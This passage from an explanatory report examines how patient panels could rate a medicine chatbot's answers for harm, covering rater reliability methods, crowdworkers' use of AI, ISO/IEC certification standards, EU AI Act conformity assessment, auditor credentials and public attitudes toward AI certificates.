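Showing patients some answers twice distinguishes erratic raters from those who consistently disagree. A patient who flags a random quarter of the answers will give the same rating twice 62.5% of the time, and has about a 6% chance of matching on at least nine of ten repeated answers. The carer would probably match on nearly all of them. A patient who always says "safe" would too, so the certifier should also include some clearly dangerous answers.

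Longer runs of identical labels can be a sign that a rater is losing attention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded when each of three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, while the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Speed did not predict agreement, so a certifier should be wary of rejecting raters only because they work fast.

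The three students agreed more often when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they did so more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the difference to scheduling and drift. The software did not show the students one another's labels, but near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within a minute could also mean that they were sitting together.

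If the panel has to apply a written standard, the certifier can test whether patients understand it without asking whether they agree with it. For example, the certifier can ask whether the standard counts a missing pregnancy warning as harmful. A patient who thinks the rule is foolish can still answer correctly. If she then marks AI answers that lack the warning as safe, the certifier knows that she is ignoring the rule rather than misreading it.

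Written reasons take more work to collect but separate error from opinion most directly. In *ToxiREX* (2026), raters of toxic comments reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, subjective differences and compatible answers, where raters had chosen differently but accepted each other's choices as equally correct. Before this review, they gave identical answers on 34 to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because raters had interpreted a comment differently.

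Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from slips and from forms that made people choose between two acceptable answers. But the raters were judging their own work, and some may have preferred to call a slip an interpretation. A certifier could have someone else read the reasons without knowing who wrote them. Others can check a reason such as "The leaflet's print is too small for my mother." A patient who cannot say why she flagged an answer has probably made a mistake.

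### Scoring raters against their peers

*Peer prediction* rewards raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, to give them a reason to be careful when nobody knows the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. Paying raters just for agreeing would not work, because they could all earn the most by saying "safe" every time.

In one version, a patient gains a point if she and a randomly chosen peer give the same label to the same answer, and loses a point if her label for one answer matches the peer's label for a *different* answer. Someone who always says "safe" gains and loses equally often, so her expected score is zero. On average, a patient's score is her observed agreement minus chance agreement, which is the numerator of kappa.

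Peer prediction therefore shares kappa's weakness. The carer would earn more by ignoring the small print, and a panel that judged every answer by its length would be paid well. Paying patients this way could suppress the dissent the certifier wants to hear.

Drazen Prelec, who studies decision-making at MIT, has developed a method that can select an informed minority's answer over the majority's. Raters give their own answer and predict how many others will give it. The method picks the answer that is more popular than the raters predicted. Suppose three of the twelve patients know the dose limit. They call the overdose harmful but predict that only 20% of the panel will agree, because they know most people aren't aware of the limit. The other nine call it safe and expect only 2% of the panel to call it harmful. The average prediction for "harmful" is 6.5%, but the actual share is 25%, so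 the method selects "harmful".

The same calculation would favour three patients who dislike blunt replies if nobody else had thought about tone, but that would not show who is right. A certifier can use surprisingly popular objections to choose which answers to investigate, without letting them decide the verdict.

### Is a person answering?

Patients can now pass many of these checks by asking a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) notes that language models answer attention checks and comprehension questions, arguably better than people do. Chatbots can also supply dose limits, so a gold test on doses could favour patients who use AI. Those patients might catch more overdoses, but the certifier recruits patients to learn what people notice and object to, and it can query a language model directly.

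The best evidence on how common this is comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific, the recruitment website that the DIVE study used. Although 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the same format as a harm judgment. Workers were paid for nearly all the assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke an explicit ban and for which a payment decision had been made.

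The true share could be higher, because three quarters of these people also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues could not see those histories. It could also be lower, since they studied only regular ChatGPT users.

The risk that raters use AI to answer depends heavily on where the certifier recruits. In 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey with 250 participants and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. The chance that at least one member of a twelve-person panel uses AI is 11% if each member has a 1% chance of doing so, and 72% if each has a 10% chance.

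Researchers disagree about how many participants are AI agents working without a person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and has not let outsiders test its detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants, depending on the platform, failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been inattentive humans.

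Even a few raters who use AI can distort the statistics. If three of the twelve patients consult the same chatbot, their marks will probably coincide, errors included. The Dawid-Skene method would treat this agreement as independent confirmation and give them more weight, peer prediction would reward them, and their shared objections could look like the carers' genuine dissent. Written reasons would not reliably expose them either. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-generated ones. They mostly relied on uncertain signs such as writing style and unusual speed.

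A panel of twelve patients is small enough to rate the chatbot in a supervised room, where they can put their phones away and explain disputed ratings aloud. Close verdicts may need hundreds of patients, most of whom would have to work online. The certifier could then invite a random sample of them to a video call, show them a few answers they had flagged, and ask what was wrong with each.

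## What do certification rules require of evidence and of auditors?

International certification rules require a certifier to show that its method works and its auditors are competent, and to have someone who did not gather the evidence make the certification decision. The rules do not reserve harm judgments for experts, and a lay panel could meet these conditions, but there would be little use for one in most current schemes. The best-known AI certificate covers how a company is managed rather than its product, and EU law lets the providers of most high-risk AI systems assess the systems themselves.

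### Certifying the company or the chatbot

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. To be certified, the company behind the medicine chatbot would have to assess the risks and likely effects of its system, decide how to deal with them, monitor the results and correct failures. An outside auditor checks that the company does this, but does not count harmful answers. A company whose chatbot gives 30 harmful answers in 100 could therefore hold the certificate if it had found the problem and was handling it under its own procedures.

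Patients' judgments could help such a company meet the standard, which requires an assessment of effects on individuals and groups and a way for outsiders to report harm. The auditor would then look at what the company did with the judgments. If a carer had reported that the chatbot relies on small print, the auditor could ask who investigated and what changed. The panel's opinion doesn't decide whether the company passes, so it wouldn't matter if another panel had never mentioned small print.

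Product certification requires more of a panel. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, requires the certifier to evaluate them against stated requirements, such as "at most 25 of 100 answers are harmful". People who took no part in the evaluation then review the results and decide whether to certify. Patients could therefore supply test results for the chatbot, but could not also decide whether to certify it.

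*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) lists both kinds of certification, along with technical tests of a system's AI components, and says testing must take account of how people interact with the system. Product certification is less developed. The Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* calls for standardised impact assessments and more work on certificates that cover more than the management system.

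One exception is a certificate from the testing company TÜV Austria that also covers the quality of the finished system. Under the approach described in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), the certifier defines the range of situations in which the system will operate, sets minimum performance according to the risk, and then tests the finished system on independent random samples.

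Random sampling matters as much for a lay panel as for a technical test. Suppose 40% of real questions to the chatbot are about combining medicines, and patients would mark 60% of its answers to those questions as harmful, but 5% of its other answers. Patients would then mark 27% of all its answers as harmful (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5%), so the chatbot should fail. If the company supplied the test questions and only 10% were about combining medicines, the share would drop to 10.5% and the chatbot would pass comfortably, however careful the patients were.

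### What a panel would have to show as a test method

A certifier that treats a lay panel as a test could borrow the rules for laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to validate methods they develop themselves, evaluate the uncertainty of their results, and compare those results with other laboratories' results where possible.

*Validation* means showing that a method suits its purpose. A laboratory might do this by measuring a sample whose composition it already knows. A certifier would similarly test the panel on a set of gold items and report how many of the harmful and safe ones the patients recognise. Suppose the average patient catches 60% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A chatbot with 36 harmful answers in 100 would then get about 0.60 × 36 + 0.05 × 64 = 24.8 marks and pass under the limit of 25.

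Once the certifier knows these two rates, it can correct the result:

estimated harmful answers per 100 = (average marks per 100 − 5) / 0.55

The 5 is the number of marks a completely safe chatbot would get, and 0.55 is the difference between the two rates. Applied to 24.8 marks, the formula gives back 36. But dividing by 0.55 also raises the typical error for twelve patients from 3.1 points, under the earlier assumptions, to 5.6 points, and more if the two rates are uncertain. A panel that often misses harm therefore needs more patients as well as the correction. The correction also assumes that patients spot the chatbot's real mistakes as well as they spot the ones the certifier planted.

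Gold items cannot validate ratings of tone. But the certifier can check whether the result depends on the order of the answers or the person running the session, and whether a much larger sample of patients gives a similar result. Passing both checks would support the claim that patients find these answers harmful, but not the claim that the answers injure anyone.

*Uncertainty* is simpler to report. If twelve patients mark an average of 22 answers as harmful, the result is 22 plus or minus about 6 at the usual 95% level, a range that includes the limit of 25. A laboratory that declares a pass or fail therefore needs a *decision rule* for how uncertainty affects the verdict. The five-point margin discussed earlier would be such a rule, and the company should know it before the panel meets.

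For the comparison between laboratories, six certifiers could each recruit a panel of twelve patients to rate the same 100 answers. Suppose the panels report averages of 19, 21, 22, 23, 25 and 34. Organisers of such comparisons commonly calculate a *z-score*, the distance between one result and the agreed value, divided by the spread they expect. If the agreed value is the median, 22.5, and the expected spread is 3.1, the last panel's z-score is (34 − 22.5) / 3.1 = 3.7. A score of 3 or more conventionally means something is wrong.

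In a chemistry laboratory, a high z-score might come from a badly calibrated instrument. A panel with a high z-score may have recruited sicker patients, read out the instructions differently or had several strict members, and its organisers would need to find out which before discarding anything. The z-scores will also look excellent if all six panels miss the same overdose.

Certification by human judgment has a precedent in food. An olive oil can be sold as "extra virgin" in the EU only if a tasting panel, normally of eight to twelve people, gives its most noticeable defect a median score of zero. Approved panels regularly taste the same oils to check that they agree, and a producer who disputes a result can ask for further tastings by other panels. But the tasters are selected and trained to recognise particular defects. Their example shows that a legal category can be based on the judgments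 of a panel applying a written standard, but it is weaker evidence for using a panel whose members each give a personal view.

### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* of a high-risk AI system before it goes on the market, but the system's provider often does this assessment itself. Outside assessments are done by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to do them. *Article 43* of the Act sets out who must do the assessment in each case. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, changes some of these rules and postpones when they apply.

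| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Depends on the product law; often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

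A provider that assesses its own system follows a procedure called internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process. ISO/IEC's definition of certification excludes this procedure because it involves no third party.

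The medicine chatbot would fall under the last row of the table if it counted as a medical device that already needs outside assessment. A notified body would then check the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device procedure. Those requirements could still change, because the Commission has to specify by August 2027 which of them it will limit for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection.

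The Act leaves one possible role for lay judgments, in the tests that providers must run on high-risk systems. Providers set the measures and thresholds for these tests in advance, and a provider could choose "patients mark at most 25 answers in 100 as harmful", though nothing obliges it to. Under internal control it would also pick the patients, and no outside body would check before launch whether it had picked lenient ones. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

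The EU's AI Office might supervise the chatbot if the same company built both the chatbot and its underlying general-purpose AI model. The Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment of such systems, though the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies. This arrangement doesn't cover medical devices or other regulated products.

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A panel's ratings describe the version its members saw, so the certifier would have to decide which updates need fresh ratings. The Act's test of "substantial" may be too loose for a chatbot whose tone can shift with a small change.

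Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of those that public authorities will use must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The missing standards

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes three layers, in which regulation sets the legal minimum, standards turn it into technical specifications, and certification independently verifies compliance with those specifications. The standards layer is mostly missing in Europe.

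A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026. It covers quality management, so it specifies how a provider should organise its work but not how much harm is acceptable. The other standards were still in development. If none of them appeared by December 2027, providers of biometric systems would generally need a notified body.

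VDE, a German engineering association, describes one of the forthcoming standards, prEN 18285, as a framework for conformity assessment. Patients who want lay evidence to count would have to make their case before such standards are finished, since a panel assembled later can only apply them. Outsiders may find the drafting hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards organisations develop these standards.

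### Certifying a person

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024, covers bodies that certify people and would apply if a scheme certified lay auditors. A new edition came out in spring 2026. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* confirms that accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, use it. IAS (2026), one such body, gives certifiers 36 months to adapt, until about spring 2029.

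The ISO/IEC final draft defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". A scheme has to state which competences a role needs and examine candidates on them. For someone auditing the medicine chatbot, these might include looking up a dose limit, applying a written definition of harm, and recording a finding so that others can reproduce it. "Cares about patients" would not qualify because no examiner could score it fairly.

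The draft uses *reliability* and *validity* more narrowly than other work on this subject. Reliability is how consistent examination scores are across times, places, examiners and versions of the examination. Validity is evidence that the assessment measures what the scheme intends. An examination could be reliable and valid in these senses and still certify two auditors who disagree about a chatbot's blunt reply to a frightened patient. Their certificates would show that both can do the job as the scheme defines it. To find out whether they reach the same verdicts, the certifier would have to have them both assess the same chatbot.

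Several rules protect candidates from unfair treatment:

- **Teaching and examining must not compromise each other.** Offering both within one organisation counts as a threat to impartiality, and examiners should not assess people they have trained unless the certifier can control the conflict of interest.
- **Access must be open.** A certifier cannot restrict certification through undue financial conditions or by requiring membership of a group.
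- **Examiners need checking too.** The certifier has to monitor how reliable and fair their judgments are, and act on any problems.
- **AI needs supervision.** A certifier that uses AI in the process must have experts validate its results, provide human oversight, and tell candidates when they are dealing with it.

The first rule would affect the Glasgow-led project if its planned framework certified auditors, since the project is also developing training.

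Certificates for people also need renewal. The certifier publishes how often holders must renew and what renewal involves, and renewal has to confirm that the holder is still competent. This suits harm judgment because raters' standards drift. Each renewal could check a rater against the same kind of reference answers that a certifier would use to check a standing panel.

A certifier that wants ordinary users' reactions should certify the people who recruit panels and run the sessions, but not the patients on the panels. A patient who has studied for an examination, passed it and audited chatbots for three years knows things that other patients do not, and may no longer notice what confuses a newcomer.

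### Credentials and mixed teams

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, in addition to the general rules for certifying management systems. The audit team needs to understand AI and its risks as well as auditing, so a patient could not carry out such an audit alone.

The general rules allow audit teams to include *technical experts*, who contribute specific knowledge but do not act as auditors. An auditor must accompany them. These experts are usually engineers or doctors, but someone who has spent years managing a parent's medicines also has specific knowledge, and a certifier could argue that this person qualifies.

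Existing credentials for individuals are mostly aimed at professionals. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers its Advanced in AI Audit credential to people who hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. PECB, a certification company, expects its ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors to have five years of work experience and 300 hours of auditing, but gives a provisional title to people who pass the examination but have no experience. The AI Governance Professional credential from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, requires no experience, but it covers AI governance in general and does not train people to run audits.

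A determined patient could therefore obtain the IAPP credential or PECB's provisional title. All these credentials mainly test knowledge of rules and methods, so they give little evidence that the holder can recognise a harmful answer or would judge it the same way a month later. The table compares what a lay auditor could contribute alone and in a team with professionals.

| Requirement | Lay auditor alone | Mixed team |
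|---|---|---|
| Apply a written standard | Yes, after training | Yes |
| Record findings that others can check | Yes, after training | Yes |
| Be free of conflicts of interest | Difficult for a user of the system | Members declare their interests, and someone outside the team decides |
| Understand how AI systems work and fail | Rarely | A specialist provides this |
| Have years of audit experience | No | The lead auditor provides this |
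| Know how people use the system at home | Often | The lay member provides this |

None of the three credentials includes the last requirement, although it is the main reason for involving patients. Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. A patient who depends on the chatbot may want it to pass so that it stays available, or to fail because it once gave bad advice. The certifier could recruit people with similar illnesses who do not use this chatbot, but it would then lose the people who know how the chatbot tends to behave.

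### What people expect a certificate to mean

British participants in a government-commissioned study wanted independent experts to certify AI. The study, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), involved 35 people who each joined two online focus groups, a week apart. They cared more about who issued a certificate than about how the issuer had checked the product, and they did not trust developers to judge their own work. For AI in healthcare, they preferred well-known bodies such as the NHS or the British Medical Association.

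The researchers also compared three kinds of certificate. Participants found "a certified product" the clearest. A product "developed by a certified AI professional" was less clear, and a product "developed by a certified AI company" was the least popular, because people assumed the company would be doing the checking. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies companies, so advertising a chatbot as the work of a certified company might reassure few people. Some of those it did reassure would probably think someone had tested the chatbot.

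A lay panel would meet the demand for independence if the company had no hand in choosing it, but it would not meet the demand for expertise. The focus groups don't show whether people would accept patients' ratings as evidence behind an expert body's certificate, because nobody asked participants about this. Many participants also doubted that imperfect humans could judge whether an AI system was fair when people disagree about what fairness is. Critics of lay panels make a similar objection.

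Experts may demand more of certification than lay users do. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary of a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users saw certification more positively and treated it as a clear sign of trustworthiness, while the experts' trust depended on how rigorous the process was. Both groups preferred independent certifiers to private companies and wanted stricter rules for high-risk systems.

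For monitoring, the experts wanted new checks when a system is updated, while the lay users favoured annual reviews. The experts have the better argument for a chatbot, whose behaviour can change overnight, but an annual review would still catch unannounced changes. On fraud, the experts emphasised technical safeguards, while the lay users emphasised strict laws and penalties. The experts also wanted certifiers of medical systems to assess how well doctor and AI perform together, which a panel that only reads the AI's answers could not judge.

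Studies of how certificates affect trust give mixed results. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues found that trust seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system unless they trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these least. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) found that labels eased worries about data more than worries about performance, which are the greater concern for a medicine chatbot.

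A certificate can also make people less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Certification at first raised their trust and lowered their vigilance, but the effect faded once they had used the system. Patients may not regain their caution in the same way. Someone who asks about a painkiller twice a year could go a long time without seeing the chatbot make a mistake, or could follow bad advice without realising it. A false pass might therefore leave them less protected than no certificate.

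The wording on the certificate could limit this. "Certified safe" would encourage patients to stop checking. A statement such as "In May, 50 patients marked an average of 18 of this version's 100 test answers as harmful; pharmacists checked the doses separately" would be harder to misread, but it would reassure fewer people, and the focus groups suggest that most would not want the detail. A certifier could print a simple mark on the product, showing the version number and an expiry date, and link it to the longer statement.
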